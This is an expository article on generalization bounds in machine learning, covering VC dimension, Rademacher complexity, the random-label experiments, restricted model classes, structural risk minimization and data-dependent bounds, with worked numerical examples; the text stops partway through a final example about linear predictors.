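# Complexity measures and restricted model classes in generalization bounds

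## What problem do complexity measures address?

A complexity measure assigns a non-negative number to every predictor a machine-learning method could produce. Researchers intend a lower number to indicate that the predictor will do about as well on new data as it did on its training data. Complexity measures belong to statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies when performance on a finite sample is a reliable guide to performance in general. Interest in them grew in the 2010s, when neural networks with millions of adjustable weights did well on new data although the theory's standard results gave no reason to expect it.

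### Risk, training error and the gap

A predictor f is a function that takes an input and returns a label. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, the input is a photograph and the label is one of ten classes, such as cat, ship or truck. A loss function scores a single prediction. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The theory assumes that all examples, both training and future, are drawn independently from one fixed but unknown distribution over input-label pairs. The standard guarantees depend on this assumption, which is a substantial one because next year's photographs may not look like this year's.

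The true risk L(f) of a predictor f is its expected loss on a new example drawn from the data distribution, which under the zero-one loss is the probability of a mistake. The training error L̂(f) is its average loss on the m training examples. The generalization gap is L(f) − L̂(f). Suppose a predictor mislabels 20 of 1,000 training photographs and would mislabel 12% of all photographs from the same source. Its training error is 2%, its true risk is 12%, and the gap is 10 percentage points.

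Nobody can compute L(f) exactly, because nobody knows the distribution. In practice, people hold back some labelled examples as a test set (10,000 of the photographs in CIFAR-10) and use the error on those as an estimate. This lets them estimate the gap but doesn't explain it. The aim of the theory is to find which property of the predictor, or of the way someone found it, keeps the gap small. A small gap alone doesn't make a predictor useful, since one with a training error of 60% and a true risk of 61% is still wrong most of the time.

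### Why a good fit can mislead

If someone fixes f before looking at the sample, its training error is an unbiased estimate of its true risk. The training error is an average of m independent trials, and for a predictor with a true risk of 10% and a sample of 1,000, it will typically be within about one percentage point of the true risk.

A learning algorithm looks at the sample first and then picks a predictor because it fits. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, 2017) gives the extreme case of a predictor that merely memorizes the training set. Its training error is zero, but its true risk may be close to that of random guessing. Selection can produce the same gap without memorization. Suppose ten examples have yes-or-no labels set by coin flips, and a thousand predictors also answer at random. Each predictor has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, but the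 chance that at least one of them does is about 62%. An algorithm that picks the best fit will therefore often have zero training error and a true risk of 50%.

The standard repair is to ask for more than accuracy about one predictor. A class F of predictors has the uniform convergence property if, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, some sample size m is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

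|L(f) − L̂(f)| ≤ ε for every f in F at once,

whatever the distribution. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out, a guarantee for all of F also covers the predictor the algorithm selects, however it selects it. The price is a restriction on F. The coin-flip example went wrong because a thousand predictors are a lot for ten examples; with three predictors, or with ten thousand examples, a perfect fit by luck would be very unlikely. But if F is too small it may contain no good predictor, and then the training error is trustworthy and bad.

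### Capacity and VC dimension

The relevant kind of size for a model class is usually called its capacity. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) express capacity as the number of examples a learner needs before training error is close to true risk, even when the learner minimizes training error. They add that this is roughly the largest number of examples on which the class can reach a small training error with random labels. The two descriptions agree because a class that can fit any labels on m examples will show a low training error on those examples whether or not there is anything to learn.

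One can count the predictors in a finite class. Most useful classes are infinite, so one instead counts the different labelings they can produce on a given set of inputs. With two possible labels, a class shatters a set of m inputs if its predictors produce all 2^m labelings of that set. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

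A straight line in the plane can classify points by giving one label to each side. Lines can produce all eight labelings of three points at the corners of a triangle, but no arrangement of four points allows all sixteen. For example, no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that, for two-label problems, a class has uniform convergence exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the guarantee gets stronger as the dimension gets smaller.

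The number of parameters can be a badly misleading measure of a model class's capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues repeat the textbook example of the sine curves sin(cx), which have only one adjustable parameter, c, but infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough oscillation can match any labels on suitably chosen points.

For neural networks, the parameter count is a reasonable first guess at the VC dimension. A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function to it, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of ReLU networks with W weights and depth d lies between a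 constant times W·d·log(W/d) and a constant times W·d·log W. So it grows roughly as the number of weights times the depth. To prove the lower bound, they constructed a network that stores a table of arbitrary labels in the binary digits of its weights, which successive layers read out in blocks. The bound includes a factor of depth because more layers can read out more digits.

Results for Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are similar in the case theorists understand best. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, studied a simplified version in which each position attends only to its highest-scoring positions. Their result again scales with depth times the number of weights, with a logarithmic factor that now includes the length of the input. For the usual softmax attention, Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and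 Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, proved an upper bound that grows as the fourth power of input length.

These results are successful mathematics but disappointing as explanations. A typical image network of the mid-2010s had about 1.6 million weights and 50,000 training images, or 33 weights per image, and the VC dimension grows with depth as well as the number of weights. With a VC dimension that large, the bound on the gap exceeds 100%, which makes it vacuous because an error rate can never be higher than 100%.

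This conclusion was open to two objections. First, VC dimension is a worst-case measure. It requires only that the class can shatter some set of inputs, and real photographs might not be such a set. Second, the training algorithm might reach only a small part of the class. The usual algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss on small batches of examples, and it may never reach the predictors that store labels in binary digits. The effective capacity would then be much lower than the nominal one.

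### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested both escapes at once. They trained standard networks twice, once on the true labels and once on random labels that stayed fixed throughout training. The images, the network, the algorithm and its settings were the same in both runs. Because the random labels had no relation to the images, one might have expected training to stall in the second run.

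It didn't. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results as percentages of images labelled correctly. Chance is 10%.

| Network | Weights | True labels, test, with regularizers | True labels, test, without | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 89.05 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 81.22 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 53.35 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
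| Perceptron, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.39 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Inception and AlexNet are image-recognition designs, and the perceptrons are plain fully connected networks. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. When the experimenters randomized only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the fraction. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels.

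Regularizers are additions to training meant to limit overfitting. Zhang and colleagues looked at weight decay (a penalty on large weights), data augmentation (altered copies of the training images, such as random crops) and dropout (switching off random units during training). The regularizers in the table are random crops and weight decay for the first two networks, and weight decay alone for the perceptrons. Without them, Inception's test accuracy fell by about three points. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 18 points, from 77.84% to 59.80%, a considerable drop but still far above the 0.1% of random guessing. Regularizers also did not reliably prevent memorization. With dropout and weight decay on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels, although the small AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization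 may help but is neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for a small generalization gap.

They also proved that even a ReLU network with one hidden layer can fit any labels on any m distinct inputs with k coordinates each, using 2m + k weights. The network first projects the inputs onto a line, so that each becomes a different number. It has one hidden unit per input, which switches on just below that input's number. Each input along the line therefore activates one more unit than the input before it, and one can set that unit's outgoing weight to correct any error left by the earlier units. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, about 103,000 weights would be enough.

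This rules out an explanation by the capacity of the full class F because a uniform convergence bound for F holds for every distribution, including one with random labels, and its value depends on F, m and δ but not on the labels. On random labels, small Inception had a training error of 0% and a test error of about 90%, so any valid bound for that class and sample size has to allow a gap of about 90 points. The same bound applies to the network trained on true labels without regularizers, so it cannot explain why that network's gap was only about 14 points.

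The appeal to effective capacity fails in the same way. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that if the algorithm could reach only a low-capacity set of predictors, the high true risk on random labels would appear as high training error, but it doesn't. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 retrospective that calls its own title "a bit of an exaggeration", explains that the result rules out only complexity measures that depend solely on the class and on data-independent properties of the algorithm. It does not rule out a measure that takes different values for the two trained networks.

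Recent evidence suggests that the two kinds of training produce quite different networks. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained sets of 20 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. With true labels, the networks largely agreed on unseen images. With one shared set of random labels, they agreed almost perfectly on the training images but disagreed on unseen ones, while each became more confident. The class F is the same for both kinds of training, so it does not reflect this difference.

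Less memorization doesn't always mean better predictions. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, attached an extra output layer to networks learning a normal task and used its accuracy on random labels as an estimate of capacity. They then added a training penalty that applied when that layer predicted the random labels well. Test accuracy rose by 1.5 points for a network on ImageNet but fell for a different network on CIFAR-100.

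### From one class to many

The remedy that Neyshabur and colleagues describe is to stop treating all predictors in F alike. A complexity measure μ gives each f in F a number μ(f) ≥ 0, and it may use the training set to do so, if one takes care in the proof. For any budget α ≥ 0, the restricted class is

F_{μ,α} = {f in F : μ(f) ≤ α}.

A larger budget allows more predictors, so each restricted class contains the classes with smaller budgets. For a linear predictor, which multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and adds the results, μ(f) could be the Euclidean length of the weight vector. F_{μ,10} then contains the linear predictors whose weight vectors have length at most 10. Even with a million coordinates, the capacity of such a class can be modest, provided the loss depends on the scale of the outputs.

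We compute μ(f) for the trained predictor f and use the capacity of F_{μ,μ(f)} in place of the capacity of F. Deriving a bound this way takes additional work, partly because the budget now depends on the outcome of training. But the random-label result is no longer an obstacle. Both small Inception networks belong to the same F, but if the one trained on true labels has a much lower μ, it also belongs to a much smaller class and gets a better bound. The number of weights cannot serve as μ because it is the same for every predictor in F, so the restricted class is either empty or all of F.

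The complexity μ(f) is a property of a single predictor, while capacity is a property of a set of predictors. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the classical theorems concern only the set. Suppose someone lists predictors in an arbitrary order before seeing any data, and lets μ(f) be the position of f in the list. F_{μ,1000} contains a thousand predictors and can shatter at most nine points, since ten points have 1,024 labelings. The guarantee for this class is good however convoluted its members are. The class of sine curves, by contrast, has infinite capacity even though each curve has a short formula.

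Anyone who proposes a complexity measure μ must prove that F_{μ,α} has low capacity when α is small, and must also give evidence that networks trained on real data have a small μ. Sterkenburg and colleagues complain that much recent work on deep learning does little more than call trained networks simple in some intuitive sense.

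## How does a limit on complexity lead to a bound on the generalization gap?

The proof is easiest when the budget α is fixed before any data is seen. It then has to bound the gap for every predictor in F_{μ,α} at once. In practice, the trained predictor's complexity is known only after training, so the proof also has to cover budgets that depend on the outcome of training.

### Rademacher complexity

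VC dimension is poorly suited to bounding the generalization gap because it is a worst-case measure and does not account for the size of a predictor's scores. Many proofs instead use Rademacher complexity, which depends on the data distribution. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) proved general risk bounds in terms of estimates of such complexities, which can be computed from the sample.

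Let ℓ(f, z) be the loss of predictor f on example z, a number between 0 and 1. Draw m examples z_1, …, z_m and flip a fair coin for each, giving a sign σ_i of +1 or −1. The Rademacher complexity of the losses is

R_m(F_{μ,α}) = E [ sup over f in F_{μ,α} of (1/m) Σ σ_i ℓ(f, z_i) ],

where "sup" is the largest value in the class (strictly, the least upper bound) and E is the average over both the examples and the signs. A predictor makes the sum large if it has high losses on the examples with a plus and low losses on those with a minus. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, motivate the definition by treating the signs as a random split of the sample into a training part and a validation part. R_m is large if, for a typical split, some predictor in the class does much better on one part than on the other.

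A class with only one predictor has R_m = 0, because the pluses and minuses cancel on average. If a class can fit any labels, it contains a predictor that is wrong on exactly the examples with a plus, so under the zero-one loss R_m = 1/2, its maximum. The random-label experiment suggests that the full class of a typical image network is close to this extreme. For a finite class of N predictors, Massart's lemma gives R_m ≤ √(2 ln N / m). With a thousand predictors and 10,000 examples, this bound is about 0.04. With ten examples, it exceeds 1/2 and is therefore useless, as the coin-flip example suggests.

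### The bound for a budget fixed in advance

Fix α and δ before drawing the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F_{μ,α} satisfies

L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ 2R_m(F_{μ,α}) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

Here 2R_m is the capacity term and the square root is the confidence term.

To prove this, let G(S) be the largest gap in the class on the sample S. Replacing one example changes each predictor's training error by at most 1/m, so it changes G(S) by at most 1/m. McDiarmid's inequality applies to any function of m independent variables with this property, and it implies that G(S) exceeds its average by more than √(ln(1/δ) / 2m) with probability at most δ, which accounts for the confidence term.

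It remains to show that the average of G(S) is at most 2R_m. The standard trick, symmetrization, is to imagine a second sample of m fresh examples z′_1, …, z′_m. The true risk L(f) is the average error of f on such a sample, so the average of G(S) is at most the average of

sup over f in F_{μ,α} of (1/m) Σ (ℓ(f, z′_i) − ℓ(f, z_i)).

Since z_i and z′_i come from the same distribution, swapping them leaves this average unchanged. The swap also reverses the sign of the i-th term, so multiplying every term by a random sign σ_i doesn't change the average either. The largest value of the whole sum is at most the largest value of its z′ part plus that of its z part. Each of these averages R_m, so the bound is 2R_m.

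Textbooks differ in the constants. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a confidence term of √(2 ln(2/δ) / m), about twice as large as the one above. *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (Foster, Kale and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general theorem that reduces to the tighter version above when the class is fixed.

The bound is useful only if someone can show that R_m(F_{μ,α}) is small. This is hard for neural networks but takes only a few lines of proof for linear predictors.

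### Linear predictors of limited norm

A linear predictor with weight vector w gives the input x the score ⟨w, x⟩ and predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. Let μ again be the Euclidean length ‖w‖, and suppose that every input has length at most 1.

With the zero-one loss, a limit on ‖w‖ would restrict nothing, because one can scale down any linear predictor's weights to meet the limit without changing its predicted labels. The loss therefore has to depend on the margin, which is y⟨w, x⟩ for labels y of ±1. The usual choice is the ramp loss, which is 1 when the margin is zero or negative, falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises to 1, and stays at 0 for larger margins. The ramp loss is never below the zero-one loss, so an upper bound on the true ramp loss is also an upper bound on the error rate.

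The ramp loss never changes faster than the score. By a result known as the contraction lemma, the Rademacher complexity of the losses is then no larger than that of the scores. For the scores of predictors with ‖w‖ ≤ B, one has to average the largest value of

(1/m) Σ σ_i ⟨w, x_i⟩ = (1/m) ⟨w, Σ σ_i x_i⟩.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most (B/m) ‖Σ σ_i x_i‖. The average of a length is at most the square root of the average squared length. Expanding the square gives the terms ‖x_i‖², which add up to at most m, and cross terms σ_i σ_j ⟨x_i, x_j⟩, which average zero because the signs are independent. So the average length is at most √m, and

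R_m ≤ (B/m) · √m = B/√m.

This argument holds for inputs with any number of coordinates, even infinitely many, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out.

If B = 10, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the capacity term is 2 × 10/100 = 0.20, the confidence term is 0.012, and the bound on the gap is about 0.21. If every training example has a margin of at least 1, the training ramp loss is zero, and with 95% confidence the predictor will mislabel at most 21% of new examples. Otherwise, the bound on the error rate is 0.21 plus the training ramp loss, which is at most the fraction of training examples with a margin below 1.

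The same inequality shows why the dimension doesn't matter. Suppose predictors of norm at most B could fit every labeling of some m inputs with a margin of at least 1. Then for any choice of signs σ_i, a predictor that fits those signs as labels has Σ σ_i ⟨w, x_i⟩ ≥ m. But the largest such sum, averaged over the signs, is at most B√m, so m can be no larger than B². This limit is reached when the inputs are orthogonal and have length 1, because the vector Σ y_i x_i then fits any labels with margin 1 and has length √m. Predictors of norm at most 10 can therefore fit every labeling of 100 inputs with this margin, but no more than 100, even if they have a million weights. If such a predictor fits 10,000 examples well with large margins, the fit has to reflect something about the data.

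μ can instead be the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If each of the d input coordinates lies between −1 and 1, then R_m ≤ B√(2 ln(2d) / m). With a million coordinates, B = 2 and 10,000 examples, the capacity term is about 0.22. The Euclidean bound would be useless here because the inputs could have length 1,000, making its capacity term 40. The absolute-value norm suits problems in which a few of many coordinates carry most of the information. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David say the choice of norm should depend on prior knowledge about the inputs and about what good predictors look like.

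### When training determines the budget

Suppose instead that no limit was set before training, and the trained linear predictor turned out to have norm 10. The proof doesn't allow us to put B = 10 into the bound afterwards and quote 0.21 again. For each budget B, the bound can fail on a set of samples with total probability up to 5%, and this set may differ between budgets. If the data also determine the budget, the probability of ending up with one whose bound fails could be well above 5%. The same selection problem makes training error misleading, because the predictor is chosen using the data on which its error is measured.

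The solution is to fix a list of budgets in advance and divide the failure probability among them. Let the budgets be α_k = 2^k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let budget α_k have failure probability δ/(k(k+1)). Because 1/(k(k+1)) = 1/k − 1/(k+1), these shares add up to exactly δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the bounds for all the budgets hold together. For any predictor f, let k be the smallest number on the list with μ(f) ≤ 2^k. Then

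L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ 2R_m(F_{μ,2^k}) + √(ln(k(k+1)/δ) / 2m)

for every f in F at once, including whichever one training produces. Apart from rounding up to the next budget, this justifies using the capacity of F_{μ,μ(f)} for a trained predictor.

A norm of 10 falls under the budget 16, with k = 4. The capacity term rises to 0.32 and the confidence term to 0.017, so the bound is about 0.34. Nearly all of the increase comes from rounding 10 up to 16, and a finer list of budgets avoids most of it:

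| Choice of budget | Budget that covers norm 10 | Capacity term | Confidence term | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 before training | 10 | 0.200 | 0.012 | 0.21 |
| Powers of 2 | 16 | 0.320 | 0.017 | 0.34 |
| Powers of 1.1 | 10.83 | 0.217 | 0.022 | 0.24 |

If the budgets are powers of 1.1, the norm falls under the 25th budget, whose share of the failure probability is only δ/650. This small share loosens the bound only slightly, because it enters through a logarithm inside a square root. One must choose the list of budgets before seeing the data, because trying several lists and reporting the best result brings back the selection problem.

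Support vector machines illustrate the difference this makes. The basic version returns the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. If some vector w* achieves such margins on the whole distribution, the learned vector is at most as long as w*, and the fixed-budget bound applies with B = ‖w*‖. But ‖w*‖ is unknown, so Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David replace it with the computable norm of the learned vector. They do this by applying the bound at budgets that are powers of 2, which makes the capacity term up to twice as large for the same norm.

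### Structural risk minimization

Once a bound holds for all predictors at once, one can choose the predictor for which the bound is lowest. This is structural risk minimization, a rule that Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in the 1970s. In the notation used here, it minimizes

L̂(f) + 2R_m(F_{μ,2^k}) + √(ln(k(k+1)/δ) / 2m),

with k again the smallest number for which μ(f) ≤ 2^k. Everything after L̂(f) is a penalty, which normally grows with the complexity of f.

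The general rule works for any sequence of classes F_1, F_2, … and any weights p_1, p_2, … that add up to at most 1. The class F_n has failure probability p_n δ. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, writes out the penalty for two-label classification with the zero-one loss. Up to a constant factor, it is

√( (VCdim(F_n) + ln(1/p_n) + ln(1/δ)) / m ).

A class can therefore have a high penalty because it is rich or because it has a low weight. If the weights shrink as 1/(n(n+1)), the penalty for being nth in the list grows only logarithmically with n, while weights of 2^−n make it grow in proportion to n.

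Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of fitting polynomials. On their small training set, the training error keeps falling as the degree rises, so a learner that minimizes only training error picks degree 10 and overfits. A polynomial of degree 2 is too simple to fit the data well. With classes ordered by degree, structural risk minimization picks degree 3, where the sum of the training error and the penalty is lowest.

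As with the arbitrary list of predictors described earlier, the bound holds for any order and any weights fixed in advance, although a poor order would probably favour worse predictors. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe choosing the weights as a weak form of committing to a hypothesis before seeing the data. Committing to a single predictor gives the tightest bound for it and none for the others, while dividing the weights among many predictors spreads the commitment. Treating each predictor as its own class leads to bounds based on description length.

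Penalties based on VC dimension have to hold for every distribution, so they can be too conservative for the one at hand. According to *Model Selection and Error Estimation* (around 2000), this criticism led researchers to look for penalties that depend on the data. Koltchinskii, in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, proposed one based on Rademacher complexity and showed that the standard VC penalties are conservative upper bounds on it. Using the data this way raises the question of how much a bound can depend on it before the proof fails.

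### Measures that use the training set

The safest use of the sample is to estimate the capacity of a class that was there before the sample. The empirical Rademacher complexity R̂_S keeps the actual training examples and averages only over the signs. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, give the resulting bound, which for losses between 0 and 1 is

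L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ 2R̂_S(F_{μ,α}) + 3√(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

The factor of 3 comes from applying McDiarmid's inequality to G(S) − 2R̂_S. Replacing one example changes G(S) by at most 1/m and 2R̂_S by at most 2/m, so their difference changes by at most 3/m. By symmetrization, the average of this difference is at most zero. In the linear example with a fixed budget of 10, suppose the training inputs have a root-mean-square length of 0.5. The capacity term is then 0.10 instead of 0.20, the confidence term is 0.037, and the bound improves from 0.21 to 0.14. However, computing R̂_S is NP-hard for some classes (*Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension*, a textbook chapter), so in practice one often needs an upper bound like the one for linear predictors.

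Letting the measure μ depend on the sample is riskier, because the restricted class then changes with the data. Neyshabur allows this if it is "done carefully", but the bound can fail otherwise. For example, let μ(f) be 0 if f labels every training example correctly and 1 otherwise. With a budget of 0, the restricted class contains exactly the predictors that fit the sample. All their training losses are zero, so R̂_S is zero, and for m = 10,000 the formula above would give a gap of at most 0.04. But the class includes predictors that memorize the sample and guess everywhere else, and their gap can be 0.5 or more.

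The mistake is in the symmetrization step. The predictors in this class have zero loss on z_i, because z_i is in the sample, but may have any loss on the fresh example z′_i. Swapping the two examples changes the class, so the average may change too. Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues give the set of predictors with the lowest training error as an example of a data-dependent class in *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets* (2024), and warn that most classical techniques are not valid for such classes.

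One can always make the argument valid by taking the union of the restricted classes over all possible samples, since that union does not depend on the sample drawn. Foster and colleagues caution that the union can be too rich to be informative. A measure that is 0 for any predictor that fits the data gives no useful restriction, because every predictor fits some sample whose labels match its predictions, so the union is all of F.

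### Margins and luckiness

Margins also depend on the training set, but they pass this test. For a linear predictor that labels every training example correctly, let μ(w) be ‖w‖ divided by the smallest training margin. A predictor with norm 50 and smallest margin 5 has μ = 10. Dividing its weights by 5 changes none of its predictions and gives it a norm of 10 and margins of at least 1. So for any sample, every predictor with μ ≤ 10 makes the same predictions as some member of the fixed class of norm at most 10, and that member has zero ramp loss on the sample. The bound for the fixed class therefore applies, and the list of budgets extends it to values of μ known only after training.

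Neyshabur gives a bound for other classes of scoring functions using the same logic. For two-label problems and a margin γ > 0, the error rate is at most the fraction of training examples with margin γ or less, plus 2R_m/γ and a confidence term, where R_m is now the Rademacher complexity of the scores. The bound depends on the sample through the training margins, while the class stays fixed. Choosing γ after training requires a list of candidate margins, each assigned a share of the failure probability, just as for budgets. Applying the bound to deep networks requires bounding R_m in terms of their weights.

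Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues (1998), in *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies*, looked for a general condition under which the data may determine the order of the classes. They used luckiness functions, which rank predictors by how favourable they look on the sample, so high luckiness corresponds to low complexity. Their proof requires, roughly, that a predictor's luckiness on the sample limits how many labelings the predictors at least as lucky can produce on that sample and a second, unseen sample combined. The measure that is 0 for every predictor that fits the sample fails this condition, because predictors that agree on the first sample can still label the second in every possible way.

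The condition is hard to satisfy. Foster and colleagues write that few truly data-dependent examples are known apart from the margin and an empirical version of VC dimension. Later work narrowed the set of predictors a proof has to cover. *Machine Learning with Data Dependent Hypothesis Classes* (Cannon, Ettinger and colleagues, 2002) extended VC theory and structural risk minimization to classes that depend on the sample. *Algorithmic Luckiness* covers only the functions a given algorithm could have learned. Its bound for the maximum-margin algorithm improves when the margin is large, and also when the weight vector is sparse and the training inputs form clusters.

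### Paying for dependence on the data

Foster and colleagues replace the luckiness condition with a requirement of stability. A data-dependent class is β-stable if, when one training example changes, every predictor in the old class has a counterpart in the new one whose loss differs by at most β on every possible example. For such classes they proved a bound with a modified Rademacher complexity and a confidence term of

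(1 + 2βm) √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

With β = 0 this is the ordinary confidence term, and with β = 1/m it is three times as large. The class of all predictors that fit the sample has β = 1, the worst possible value, because a predictor that fits the old sample may be wrong on the new example, which every predictor in the new class gets right. Linear predictors of limited norm that use features learned from the same sample are more promising. Their class depends on the data only through the features, so it is stable if the feature-learning method is stable.

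Dupuis and colleagues instead charge for the dependence. They assume a prior, a probability distribution over possible classes that someone fixes without the training data, much as in PAC-Bayes bounds. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of classes that training produces lies from this prior. If the divergence is at most a known K, their result gives an average gap of at most twice the average empirical Rademacher complexity plus

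3√((K + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

When training leads to one class with prior probability p, the divergence is ln(1/p). The same term appears in the structural risk minimization bound for a class of weight p, so the list of budgets is a simple case of the same idea. The budget 16 has weight 1/20, which makes the term ln 20, or about 3.

The divergence term also fixes the example that failed earlier. If the labels are coin flips, each of the 2^m possible labelings of the inputs has a different set of models that fit it perfectly, and no prior can give all of these sets a high probability. The divergence K is then at least m ln 2 on average, or about 6,900 for 10,000 examples. With K = 6,900, the extra term is about 1.8, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be for a class that includes models that memorize the training labels.

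Leroux and colleagues show that most recent data-dependent bounds have this form. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the largest gap in a data-dependent class is at most

√( (complexity of the class + dependence on the data + ln(1/δ)) / m ).

The class is usually the path of weight vectors visited during training. This is also a restricted class, for a measure that is 0 on the path and 1 elsewhere. A bound for this class holds at every point on the path, so it remains valid if someone uses the data to decide when to stop training. One of several ways to measure the path's complexity is to connect the visited points by the shortest possible tree and add up the lengths of its branches, each raised to a fixed power, so that points close together add little to the total.

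The dependence term is the weak point of these bounds. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) observes that a family of them use different complexity measures but all include an information term. Leroux and colleagues call such terms essentially intractable for stochastic gradient descent and for Adam, another common training algorithm. Even if a measured path looks simple, it does not give a numerical bound without a value for the dependence term.

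The survey says one way to remove the term is to assume that the whole path is stable when training examples change. The bound then holds only on average over samples, and it shrinks with the cube root of the stability constant. With m = 10,000 examples, a stability constant of 1/m and losses between 0 and 1, the bound would be at least 0.19 before counting the complexity of the path. Leroux and colleagues consider this the only known approach for algorithms such as Adam, and it requires first establishing that the path is stable.

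## Why can a preference for low complexity be enough when the full class can fit anything?

The list of budgets gives every predictor f in F its own bound on the gap, based on its complexity μ(f). This bound, written pen(μ(f)), consists of the capacity and confidence terms for the smallest budget that covers f, and it never falls as μ(f) rises. These facts are enough to show that a learner can do well in a class of any size if some good predictor has low complexity and training prefers low complexity.

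### The oracle inequality

Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|L(f) − L̂(f)| ≤ pen(μ(f)) for every f in F at once.

The earlier bounds limit only L(f) − L̂(f), but the same proof works with the two terms exchanged, and giving each direction half of δ covers both. Let f̂ be the choice of structural risk minimization, the predictor with the lowest value of L̂(f) + pen(μ(f)). Let f* be any predictor in F that we want to compare it with. Then

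L(f̂) ≤ L̂(f̂) + pen(μ(f̂))

≤ L̂(f*) + pen(μ(f*))

≤ L(f*) + 2pen(μ(f*)).

The first line applies the bound to f̂ and the third applies it to f*. The second line holds because f̂ minimizes the sum.

Statisticians call this an oracle inequality. As Sterkenburg explains, the error term depends on where the best predictor lies, which the learner doesn't know. But the inequality holds for every f* at once, so f̂ does nearly as well as the best compromise between low risk and low complexity in F.

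The guarantee does not depend on the capacity of F, so it would stay the same if one added enough high-complexity predictors to F to fit every labeling of the sample. The VC dimension of F may even be infinite. Sterkenburg proves that, in that case, a learner that only minimizes training error cannot have a guarantee in which the required sample size depends on f* but not on the data distribution.

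The drawback is that the required sample size depends on f*. For linear predictors of norm B, the capacity term is 2B/√m, so ignoring confidence terms, it takes about 16B²/ε² examples to bring the risk within ε of that of f*. That is 160,000 examples to come within 10 percentage points of a predictor of norm 10, and 16 million for one of norm 100. If f* is a single predictor chosen before seeing the data, its training error is a good estimate of its risk. The second penalty then shrinks to a small confidence term, and about a quarter as many examples are enough. But nobody can say in advance how many examples a problem will need, because nobody knows the norm of the best predictor.

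Neural networks often train until they fit the data perfectly, without minimizing any such sum. There is a version of the argument for this case too. Suppose f* fits the training data perfectly, and let f̂ be the lowest-complexity predictor that does so. Then μ(f̂) ≤ μ(f*), and

L(f̂) ≤ pen(μ(f̂)) ≤ pen(μ(f*)).

The preference need not be exact. If training finds a predictor that fits the data perfectly and has at most twice the complexity of f*, its risk is at most pen(2μ(f*)). However, this argument requires a low-complexity predictor that fits every training label, which is a strong assumption when some labels are wrong.

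Both versions require that F contain a good predictor of low complexity and that training be biased toward low complexity, two premises Neyshabur also names. This bias can come from an explicit penalty, or it can be implicit, meaning that the training algorithm tends to reach some well-fitting predictors rather than others even without a penalty.

### An example with one shared direction

Take two-label data in which each input has the form

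x = 0.1·y·e₀ + √0.99·z.

Here y is the label, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and e₀ is a fixed unit vector shared by all inputs. Each input's z is a unit vector orthogonal to e₀, drawn at random from a trillion mutually orthogonal directions, so 10,000 training inputs will almost certainly have 10,000 different z vectors. Every input has length 1, and only 1% of its squared length comes from the part that depends on the label.

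The weight vector 10e₀ has norm 10 and classifies every input correctly, in the training set or not, with a margin of 10 × 0.1 = 1. A vector of norm about 9.95 gives the same margins on the training set by also putting a little weight on the serial numbers. This is the smallest possible norm, because if w gives every training example a margin of at least 1, its inner product with the average of the vectors y_i x_i is also at least 1. That average has length √(0.01 + 0.99/10,000), or about 0.1005, so w must have norm at least 1/0.1005, or about 9.95.

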